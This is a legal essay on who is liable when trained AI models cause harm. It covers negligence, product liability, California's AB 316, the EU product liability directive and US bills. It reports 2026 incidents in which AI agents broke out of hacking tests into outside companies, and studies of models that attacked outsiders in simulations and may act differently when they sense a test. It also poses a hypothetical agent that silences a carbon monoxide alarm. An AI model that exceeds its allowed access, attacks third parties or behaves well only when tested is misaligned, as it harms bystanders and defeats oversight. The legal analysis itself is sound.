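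Hugging Face would also have to prove causation. If OpenAI had stopped the test on June 27, made the same repairs and restarted it a week later, the agents might have escaped anyway. Hugging Face would have a stronger argument that a proper investigation in June would have uncovered the message board and led to a much longer halt.

OpenAI's blog post says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report uses "could" instead of "should". The blog post's wording would help a plaintiff more, but neither version settles whether OpenAI took reasonable care by the standards of the time.

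### When surprise stops being an excuse

Each published incident makes the next one more foreseeable, much as a dog's first bite puts its owner on notice. Before July 21, a developer could say that it had never heard of agents breaking out of a test and into another company. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet. A developer that kept running such tests that autumn without checking their internet connections would have had much less excuse.

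The AISI figures show how quickly surprise can turn into expectation. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. If someone repeated the exercise ten times under the same conditions, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one such run would be

1 − (34/43)¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

A tester who had read the report and changed nothing would expect some run to go wrong without knowing which, as the blood services did with their infected bags. AISI warned in August that "what we have seen during this incident could become more common", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*.

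To measure how widespread the behavior was, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises with no connection to the real internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Six models sometimes tried to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

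AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it to the public. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The behavior was therefore a known by-product in this model. OpenAI could respond that AISI had switched off the safeguards in customers' versions. In OpenAI's own follow-up tests, ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That would be a good defense for the public product, but it would not excuse another test without those safeguards.

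These simulations are imperfect evidence. GPT-6 Astra usually correctly noted in its reasoning that the results were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real network. Newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognizing a test. A developer who read that and still relied on a good score would be taking a known risk.

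### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main body of tort law for advanced AI. Much earlier scholarship on AI liability took the opposite view, partly because it dealt with narrow systems such as self-driving cars and medical devices. The same language model can be used as a chatbot or as an agent with access to a company's computers. Negligence can apply to all such uses because it doesn't require a product, a sale or a customer.

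He also thinks negligence accounts better for benefits that a developer can't charge for. Suppose a model that finds security flaws costs $10 million a year to run and earns $14 million. Its discoveries also save strangers $20 million, but even with every reasonable precaution it does $6 million of damage. Under strict liability, the developer loses $2 million a year and shuts the model down, although the world is better off with it. Under negligence, a careful developer pays no damages and keeps the model running.

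The drawback is that the victims then bear the $6 million themselves. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the benefits that developers don't charge for, which developers have an interest in exaggerating. Strict liability with a public subsidy could in principle keep the useful model running and still pay the victims, but someone would have to work out the right subsidy.

Ramakrishnan does not think negligence law is ready as it stands, and proposes two changes. One would extend the duty of care to cases where a model causes financial or emotional harm by behaving much as a person does when committing a serious wrong. The duty now covers only some purely financial harm, which could be a problem for Hugging Face, whose losses were probably things like staff time and investigators' fees. The extended duty would cover an agent that breaks into a company's servers, but probably not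 one that gives an investor an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong.

His second proposal is based on the malfunction doctrine from products liability. If the brakes of a new car fail on the drive home from the dealer, a jury may infer that they were defective even if the crash destroyed them. Ramakrishnan would let a jury similarly infer carelessness when a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect. Hugging Face could then get its case to a jury by proving the break-in, without identifying the engineer who made a mistake or the weights responsible. OpenAI could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

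This would answer the found-behavior argument directly, because the plaintiff would no longer have to explain how training produced the behavior. But the inference depends on the assumption that careful developers' models seldom do such things. The equivalent assumption is sound for brakes on new cars, which hardly ever fail unless somebody has made a mistake. A break-in is good evidence of carelessness if a careless developer's agents would break into a stranger's system ten times a year and a careful developer's only once, but it is no evidence if both would do so five times. Six of the eight models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested sometimes attacked outsiders, which could mean that several companies were careless or that nobody yet knows how to prevent such attacks.

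It is also hard to compare a model with a human wrongdoer because many crimes depend on what the person believed. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its targets were simulated. A human tester who honestly believed that would usually lack criminal intent. In July, Anthropic largely accepted the model's statements and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. By September, it had changed its view and regretted making such strong claims. When its researchers replayed the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

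AISI's researchers found a similar mismatch. Mythos 5 often continued an attack even though, when they asked it separately about the same situation, it answered that the attack would harm a real person. Ramakrishnan's test would be easier to apply if courts looked only at what a model did. They could then find that breaking into a company's servers resembles a crime closely enough to meet the test, without deciding whether the model believed anything.

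### Proof, cost and unsettled standards

The 2026 incidents suggest that victims have a better chance of proving carelessness than critics of negligence such as Mukherjee and Chang think, at least for decisions people make around a model. OpenAI's reports give the dates of the alarms and the advice that followed, and Anthropic's list the checks that could have prevented its incidents.

Proving that a developer trained its model carelessly would be much harder. Anthropic had full access when it searched its own training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and it still found no single root cause. It suspects that more alignment training has reduced the problem in newer models. An outsider with a court order and a hired expert is unlikely to do better. Plaintiffs will therefore probably focus on sandboxes, monitoring and ignored alarms, and leave careless training largely unexamined.

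Victims also need to know about an intrusion. When Anthropic traced its first three incidents, it reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The runs behind the four incidents each lasted from about ten to 34 hours, so even reading the records is expensive. A company that spent $20,000 cleaning up after an agent would have little reason to spend $500,000 proving that the developer should have watched its logs. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would reduce that cost but not remove it, because the developer would still bring its own experts.

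Another objection is that nobody has settled what a careful AI developer does. A court can compare a surgeon accused of negligence with other surgeons, and a developer that left internet access on during a hacking test in June 2026 could have pointed out that the British government's experts did the same. Common practice is useful evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive, because a whole industry can be careless.

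Standards have begun to form since then. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. Anthropic has set requirements for outside partners who run unreleased models without safeguards. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its stronger models in tests where they can use tools, and expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. But once several companies have adopted a precaution, they and their competitors will find it harder to call it unreasonable in a later case.

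The most troubling objection is Ramakrishnan's own warning that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for risks. After its first review, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar cases. If it had never looked, some of the organizations might not have learned that they had a reason to sue.

Negligence law can punish a developer for failing to look for risks, but that threat is weak if nobody outside the company hears of the accident. Both companies did publish, so fear of liability does not always keep developers silent. However, Hugging Face had announced a break-in five days before OpenAI admitted its part in it. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event is not enough by itself and is in some ways perverse. He wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate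 risks properly. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, examine its incidents and question its staff, but the arrangement is voluntary.

### Robby Starbuck and the statements nobody wrote

A similar problem about fault arises when a model invents a damaging story. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over answers from Bard, the predecessor of its Gemini chatbot. He alleges that Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for his execution. On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal. She recognized that it raised new questions about AI in defamation law, but she decided the motion on ordinary precedents and left those questions for a later stage.

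Fault will be one of the hardest of those questions. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation generally has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, while a private person usually has to prove only negligence. The found-behavior argument is strongest against the public-figure standard, since no one at Google wrote the sentences or is likely to have read them before Bard produced them. It is weaker against negligence, because any developer knows that language models sometimes invent facts about real people. It also weakens once somebody complains, because a company that learns its chatbot keeps calling a particular person a rapist and does nothing can hardly claim that it didn't know.

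Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model. If that were true, the answers would be specified behavior and the argument would not apply. But he says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams would not rule out, before the two sides had exchanged evidence, that the chatbot could examine its own programming. She was probably right not to decide a technical question without evidence, but the allegation deserves little weight on its own. A chatbot can make false statements about its training just as it can about Starbuck, and Google's records would be a far better source.

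### A lawsuit to stop development

In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on a California statute about unfair business practices and seeks a court order rather than compensation for a particular accident. It begins with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, then alleges that developers later investigated thousands of similar events, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. The companies have not yet answered these allegations at trial.

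The plaintiffs say that the companies do not fully understand their own systems and know they have no reliable way to control them. A defendant making the found-behavior argument might use nearly the same facts to show that it couldn't have foreseen a particular harm, but the plaintiffs use them to argue that the companies should stop building the systems. Negligence law partly supports the plaintiffs' argument. A driver who knows that his brakes fail at random can't defend driving the car by saying that he couldn't predict when they would fail.

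The analogy is too simple for a technology with large benefits, and a court could not use it to decide which models to stop or for how long. Much of the complaint's opening also consists of executives' warnings about catastrophe, some more than ten years old. A 2015 remark that AI might end the world does not show that OpenAI should have stopped a test on June 27, 2026, and the alarm that day is much better evidence that it should have.

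According to the complaint, Anthropic told investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the insurance industry to cover. If so, even a victim who proved negligence might collect only a fraction of the loss, and a developer that expects to be bankrupt after a disaster has less financial reason to prevent one. A fine or safety rule that applies before an accident doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay for the damage.

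## California and the European Union: statutes on AI that acts or learns on its own

Judges in the chatbot and hacking cases must apply rules older than trained models, but legislatures can write new ones. California has banned the defense that an AI system acted by itself. The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to cover software, including software that changes after people start using it. Bills in the US Congress would go further than California's law, but none has passed.

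### California's ban on blaming the machine

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, better known by its bill number, AB 316, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed a plaintiff. They may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to remind tenants about late rent. One winter night the agent shuts off a tenant's heating, and her pipes freeze and flood the apartment. The landlord might say that he never ordered this and that the agent decided on its own. American courts sometimes excuse a defendant when an independent person steps in and causes the damage, such as a vandal who breaks into a building site and starts a crane. AB 316 bars the landlord from making the same argument about his AI agent.

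Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who introduced AB 316, cites cases where AI "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* traces the bill's reasoning to IBM's 1979 point that computers can't be accountable. If they make decisions anyway, the people who built, modified or deployed them have to answer for the results. LegiScan's *CA AB316* records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0.

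The statute defines AI as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to produce its outputs. A developer therefore can't escape the statute by arguing that it found its model through training rather than engineering it, because the model is still machine-based.

But the ban is narrow, because the Civil Code still lets a defendant raise other defenses, including evidence about causation and foreseeability and evidence that someone else was partly at fault. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), the version Krell introduced that January, had no clause preserving these defenses. The Senate amended the bill in September to clarify which defenses and evidence remained, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316*, an analysis of the later bill. Legislators thus seem to have protected the foreseeability defense on purpose.

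A developer in California can therefore still make most of the negligence version of the found-behavior argument. It can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected a model to behave that way, though it can't argue that the model caused the harm and the company did not. It can also try to show that the plaintiff would have been hurt anyway, or that a customer caused the problem by retraining the model on bad data.

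The same evidence may support both a permitted argument and a forbidden one. The landlord could use the agent's logs to show that nobody could have foreseen its plan, but not to show that the agent, rather than the landlord, was responsible for carrying it out. Jurors may find it hard to consider the logs only for the permitted purpose.

AB 316 has even less effect on the design version of the argument. The statute concerns who caused the harm, while the design version holds that there is no plan for a court to judge. A developer could accept responsibility for everything its model does and still deny that the model was defective. AB 316 also creates no new right to sue. The tenant would still have to prove that the landlord was careless, and a chatbot user suing over a defective product would still have to persuade a court that software is a product. The statute took effect on January 1,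 2026, and many of the coordinated ChatGPT lawsuits concern events in 2025, so their judge may have to decide whether it applies to them.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI governance, has drafted a model state bill with a wider ban, under which defendants could not plead that a model "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design". In an ordinary negligence case, this rule would come close to calling people careless for failing to guard against something nobody could have expected. But the draft imposes strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most capable ones. It declares developing and releasing them abnormally dangerous, a label American courts have long applied to blasting with explosives. Developers would be liable however careful they were, so it makes sense to rule out the defense that a model acted unexpectedly.

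### Software becomes a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive that governed the English case on infected blood. It covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The original date was December 9, which would have left products released that day under neither directive, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.

The directive's new definition of a product includes software, whether paid or free. This settles for Europe whether software is a product, which American courts are still debating. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, such as a small model that a student trains and gives away. The exemption would probably not cover a company that publishes a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services.

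A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider all the circumstances, and the product's design is only one of many listed. The claimant therefore doesn't have to show that the developer planned a chatbot's behavior. The list also includes foreseeability, but only of how people will use the product. A court could ask whether a developer should have foreseen that lonely teenagers would confide in its companion chatbot, without having to ask whether the developer foresaw the chatbot's reply.

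If the directive had covered GPT-4o in April 2025, some of the circumstances it lists would have helped an injured user. For example, a court must take into account any recall or similar safety measure by the manufacturer, and OpenAI's return to the previous version would probably count as one.

But another provision would have helped OpenAI. A product is not defective solely because a better one exists, even if the better one came out earlier. A claimant could have used the previous version of GPT-4o as evidence of how safe people could expect a chatbot to be, but would have needed to show more than that the previous version was better.

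The directive also singles out products whose whole purpose is to prevent damage. If a company sells schools a filter that alerts staff to suicidal messages, and the filter misses one, the court must take that failure into account when deciding whether the filter is defective. This comes close to the "perfection tax" that Geistfeld fears for AI safety measures, but it is milder because the failure does not prove a defect by itself.

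### Products that keep changing

The manufacturer of Matthias's self-adjusting elevator might say that the machine was sound when sold and went wrong later. The directive still excuses a manufacturer who shows that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control or to the manufacturer's failure to supply an update needed for safety.

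A court must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The elevator's self-taught habits would thus be part of the case against it, rather than an excuse for its maker. (The stranded executive still would get nothing, because the directive does not compensate people for missing an expensive meeting.)

A manufacturer has control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, either itself or through another company, so a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers clearly has control. In most American courts, that developer could insist that the chatbot be judged by the standards of its release date. It can't do so under the EU rule, which uses the date the product leaves the manufacturer's control. For a chatbot, that may not happen until the developer shuts it down.

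Retraining may also count as a substantial modification under the directive. Where product safety rules don't define the term, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a hazard or makes one worse. A dangerous side effect of retraining is therefore more likely to make the modification substantial if nobody planned it.

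This matters most when one company changes another's model. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies or uses it commercially, takes on a manufacturer's liability unless it proves that the defect relates to a part its modification did not affect. A garage that replaces a car's seats can easily show that it left the brakes alone. But given Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code, a company that fine-tunes a model to write software can't assume that the model's medical advice is unaffected. It could put the same medical questions to the original model. If both versions give the same bad answers, the defect probably predates the fine-tuning.

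American and Chinese developers can't avoid this liability by staying outside Europe. If the manufacturer is based elsewhere, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. A developer also can't use its terms of service to limit its liability to injured users.

### Evidence from inside the company

A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. As in the American chatbot cases, the developer holds most of the evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understood form. For example, a chart of how often two versions of a chatbot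 agreed with users' delusions could be very useful to a judge, who would learn nothing from a file of billions of weights.

Courts will presume that a product is defective in several situations:

- The developer fails to disclose evidence that it was required to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.

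The rule on obvious malfunctions resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal for American negligence law, except that the court presumes a defect rather than carelessness. It would work well against a cooking assistant that recommends drain cleaner as a salad dressing. It would be less useful against a chatbot that, over six months, was slightly too encouraging to a man with delusions, because each answer, taken alone, might not look like a malfunction.

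The provision most relevant to the found-behavior argument covers claimants who face excessive difficulty in proving a defect, or that the defect caused harm, because the technology is too complicated. If such a claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely, the court must presume it, and the developer has to rebut the presumption. A developer that says nobody can tell which weights produced a harmful answer is therefore helping the claimant establish the difficulty.

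The directive does not define "likely", so the value of this presumption may vary between countries. In Germany, a judge ordinarily has to be convinced that a fact is true, so having to show only that it is likely could make a big difference. In Ireland, where civil courts already decide on the balance of probabilities, the presumption may make very little difference.

A weakness of the disclosure rule is that it covers only evidence the developer has. A developer that never tested its chatbot for sycophancy has no results to hand over. The claimant would then have to test the chatbot independently, which may be impossible if the developer has since replaced it.

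### Could anyone have discovered the defect?

The directive keeps the development-risk defense, which is a developer's best remaining chance to argue that a behavior was undiscovered. The developer must prove that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It does not matter what the developer's own staff knew or what a reasonable company would have spent on finding out.

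On that wording, the defense should not cover behavior that thorough testing could have revealed. Take again the chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 10,000 conversations. If its developer runs 30,000 test conversations of the same kind, the chance of seeing the problem at least once is

1 − (0.9999)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

At one cent per conversation, the test costs $300. A developer that did not run it might truthfully say that no one had discovered the behavior, but could hardly claim that it was impossible to discover with scientific methods.

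If the dangerous advice is rarer, appearing once in 100 million conversations, the developer needs about 300 million tests to have the same chance of seeing it, at a cost of $3 million. Read literally, the directive still rules out the defense, because the method is known and the testing just costs more. That is harsh on a small company, but less so on one the size of OpenAI. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had one conversation a week, behavior that rare would have appeared about five times a week.

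A developer could object that this arithmetic holds only if testers know what to look for. Users can type an endless variety of messages, and a harmful answer may depend on a sequence of them that nobody would think to try. This is the strongest argument for applying the defense to trained models. If courts reject it, the defense will protect almost no developer, because anyone can in principle discover any answer by typing the right words. A court might therefore ask whether testers using the best methods available anywhere would have found the behavior, rather than whether a tester could have found it by chance.

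Even that more generous test leaves many surprising behaviors outside the defense, because it depends on whether people could discover the defect, not whether they could have predicted or explained it. Training on insecure code was a surprising cause of wider misbehavior, but anyone who asked the model the right few questions would soon have seen the misbehavior. The defense also doesn't help a developer that knows about a defect and can't fix it.

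A developer has a better claim to the defense if its model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, as newer Claude models may. If a model behaves well in every possible test but badly in real use, the developer could truthfully say that testing would not have revealed the defect. But the developer would also have to show that other methods, such as monitoring real use, would not have revealed it.

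A developer that still controls its product may lose the defense as knowledge advances. The directive refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" during the period when the manufacturer controlled it. A court is more likely to expect the developer to keep up with what people learn while its chatbot is running than to let it choose the earlier date, because that choice would make the words about control almost pointless. The defense would then stop covering a behavior that nobody could have discovered in January if researchers published a way to detect it in March.

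Under this objective standard, unlike the common-law rule for dogs, a developer gains nothing by not looking for defects, because it has to pay for any defect it could have found. It may still prefer not to write down what its testers say, since a claimant can ask for the records.

Member states can also remove the defense, which would make developers liable even for defects that nobody could have found. A state may keep an existing law that excludes the defense if it notifies the European Commission by December 9, 2026. It may also pass a new one for specific categories of product, if that serves the public interest and goes no further than necessary. A state could try to do this for companion chatbots used by children, for example, but it would have to justify the measure to the Commission and then wait up to six months before adopting it.

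### National deadlines and a withdrawn proposal

Member states also have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Their rules may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive unless it allows this. The deadline matters because an injured person can't normally rely on a directive alone when suing a private company. If a country is late, its judges will have to interpret the existing statute in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording permits. If the statute defines a product as a physical object, they may be unable to treat software as a product.

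The directive will also leave some victims of AI without a claim. It compensates only human beings, for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, or property or data used only for work. If it had applied to OpenAI's intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face would have received nothing, because it is a company.

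The directive partly closes the gap that American products liability leaves for models a developer uses only internally. A company that makes a product for its own use is a manufacturer, and the first commercial use of that product in the European Union can count as putting it into service. If a developer's internal agent in Paris deleted the family photos from a stranger's computer, the stranger might have a claim.

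The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, including some that product liability does not cover. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The 2026 intrusions revived the debate. For *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants a renewed European approach to AI liability. Uuk said several members, including Benifei and Axel Voss, think the intrusions exposed legal gaps that leave individuals and businesses only partly protected. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president for technology, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

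Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power under the AI Act to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and to fine them. Those powers may prevent accidents, but fines, unlike damages under a liability law, do not compensate a company whose servers an agent broke into. Benifei and Voss therefore have the better argument on compensation, although national negligence law may still help some victims.

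### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law, so plaintiffs would no longer have to establish state by state that they are products. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds on which a developer could be liable: careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, and selling a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. Companies that deploy someone else's system would be liable if they substantially modified or intentionally misused it, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*.

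The bill's definition of design may give developers a defense. CongressDocket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* summarizes the definition as covering a product's intended characteristics. OpenAI could then argue that flattery was not part of GPT-4o's design because OpenAI never intended it. A plaintiff could answer that OpenAI did intend to use the reward signal that encouraged the flattery, and was careless in doing so. The plaintiff could also rely on the separate ground for unreasonably dangerous products, which does not depend on carelessness.

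The sponsors argue in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* that AI companies often rush products to market without designing them for safety. They cite the deaths of several teenagers who had used chatbots. The Transparency Coalition, a supporter quoted in the committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, points out that product liability already covers products from car brakes to aspirin.

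The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. National Law Review warns that this raises concerns about fairness and due process, the constitutional protection against arbitrary treatment. A company that released a chatbot in 2024 could not have taken account of a law that did not exist. This objection is weaker where the bill only restates duties that state law already imposed. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. AB 316 would therefore probably survive.

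The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and in late August 2026 PolicyRisk still listed its status as only introduced. Unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Unintended actions against third parties

After the 2026 intrusions, legislators turned their attention to victims like Hugging Face. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley's position puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu,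 *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026 and a discussion draft on December 2. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

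This liability provision and the found-behavior argument both start from the fact that nobody intended what the model did, but they lead to opposite results. The fact that OpenAI did not intend to break into Hugging Face would help bring the case within the provision. The provision would help someone like Garcia's son less, because he was using the chatbot himself and so was not a third party in the ordinary sense.

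Courts would still have to decide whose intentions count. Suppose a thief asks a developer's agent to break into a bank, and it does. The thief intended the break-in, but the developer did not. If only the developer's intentions matter, the developer would be liable for nearly every crime that customers commit with its agent. If the customer's intentions also matter, the provision would cover only agents that exceed their instructions, which is closer to what happened in July.

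The sponsors base their argument mainly on those incidents. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says companies are writing their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". Maloy, the only Republican of the three, wants developers to show they have done the necessary work before their systems are widely used.

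Critics have focused on strict liability, and their objections would apply to this draft to the extent that it makes developers pay without proof of carelessness. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies to take safety seriously*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The worry about open-source AI is the most persuasive. A company that publishes its weights can't monitor how strangers use them or take them back, so it might stop publishing if it had to pay for every accident. A developer that had to pay for a hospital's mistakes with its model might prefer to run the medical service itself and keep the profits. That could hurt competition, though it would also put the model under the control of the company that knows it best.

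The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors have not yet introduced it as a bill. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast.

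## One accident under five liability rules

Scholars disagree about which liability rule should govern trained models, and their proposals are easier to compare when applied to the same accident. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that runs the boilers and ventilation in apartment buildings. The agent switches off a carbon monoxide alarm that keeps interrupting its work, and the gas injures several tenants and a neighbor in the house next door. Nobody at the company told the agent to silence alarms. It learned to do this in training, perhaps because it earned more reward when nothing interrupted a task.

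The engineers did have some warning. An earlier model had sometimes ignored alarms in simulations, so before release they put the chance that the new one had the habit at 10%. If it did, they expected accidents costing $40 million in total. A test would cost $1 million and would find the habit, if present, 80% of the time. A fix would cost another $2 million, and nobody could design it without the test results. The test was therefore worth

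0.1 × 0.8 × ($40m − $2m) = $3.04 million

which is about three times what it cost. On average, the developer's choice has these consequences:

| | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and fixing | $0 | $1.16 million |
| Harm to other people | $4 million | $0.8 million |
| Total | $4 million | $1.96 million |

Testing does not remove all the harm, because it leaves a 2% chance (0.1 × 0.2) of an unfixed habit. Most of the proposals would make a developer pay if it skipped the test. They disagree mainly about the remaining $0.8 million.

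Shrestha's *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?* distinguishes harm from human design, such as a flaw in the code, from harm caused by an AI's own judgment, which people influence but do not design. Silencing the alarm looks more like the second kind, but the arithmetic is the same for both kinds.

### Negligence

A developer that skipped the test was careless, because it could have avoided an expected $3.04 million of loss for $1 million. A 10% chance of such a harmful habit was reason enough to test for it, even if the developer had neither specified the habit nor known that the agent had it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on injuries caused by AI agents, similarly argues that a developer should not escape liability just because the path from model to injury was novel or obscure.

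A developer that ran the test and missed the habit was not careless, so under negligence the victims and their insurers bear the $0.8 million. Ramakrishnan defends this rule partly because it lets careful developers keep offering models that also benefit strangers.

The tenants must prove both that the developer was careless and that the test would probably have prevented their injuries. The second is easy to prove if the test finds the habit 80% of the time. If it finds the habit only 40% of the time, the test is still worth $1.52 million, so skipping it is still careless. But the test would probably have missed the habit, so under the ordinary rules of proof the developer would pay nothing.

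Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability, has argued that this requirement will defeat many claims against AI developers. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax it when they have good evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and such an accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Under that reasoning, the tenants' claim could still reach a jury.

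Weil argues more broadly, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, that courts examine too little. After a collision, for example, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth making in a large SUV. Suppose the agent would earn its developer only $500,000 in profit after testing and fixing, and would benefit nobody else. Releasing it causes an expected $800,000 of harm to others, so the developer should keep it off the market. A court that looked only at the testing would find nothing wrong.

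In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil extends this complaint to behavior that current science cannot predict or prevent. He argues that a court then cannot identify a precaution that was missed. This is very close to the found-behavior argument. Ramakrishnan answers that the release itself can be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

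Ramakrishnan also looked for a case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI says instead that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly. Defendants have a good reason to avoid this form of the found-behavior argument, because a company that says it could not control a dangerous model may lead a jury to ask why it released one, and perhaps to award punitive damages.

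### Product liability

Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, wants courts to put the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Here, that is clearly the developer. The tenants can't test the agent, and if a thousand landlords each paid $1 million for the test, they would spend $1 billion to learn what the developer could have learned by paying for it once. Under this approach, courts would not have to trace the agent's decision through its weights.

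Sharkey compares AI systems to drugs in answering critics who say product liability can't cope with systems that learn or respond to their users. The US Food and Drug Administration requires three phases of trials before it approves a drug, but doctors learn much more about its risks once a larger and more varied population takes it. Lawsuits give manufacturers a reason to keep looking for those risks. Sharkey would similarly expect an AI developer to keep monitoring its product after sale. If three landlords reported silenced alarms in the first month, the boiler company would have to warn the other landlords.

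Another critic, Bryan Choi, objects that product liability treats an AI system as an object and plays down the human work behind it. Sharkey answers that a plaintiff can use that work as evidence, including how the developer set up training, cleaned the data and tested the model.

The tenants' reasonable alternative design would be the same agent with the $2 million fix. That should be enough against a developer that skipped the test. If the developer ran the test and it came back clean, most American courts would probably find no defect, because the developer had no way of knowing that there was anything to fix. A court that judged with hindsight would find one, since it would know that a $2 million change could have prevented $40 million of harm.

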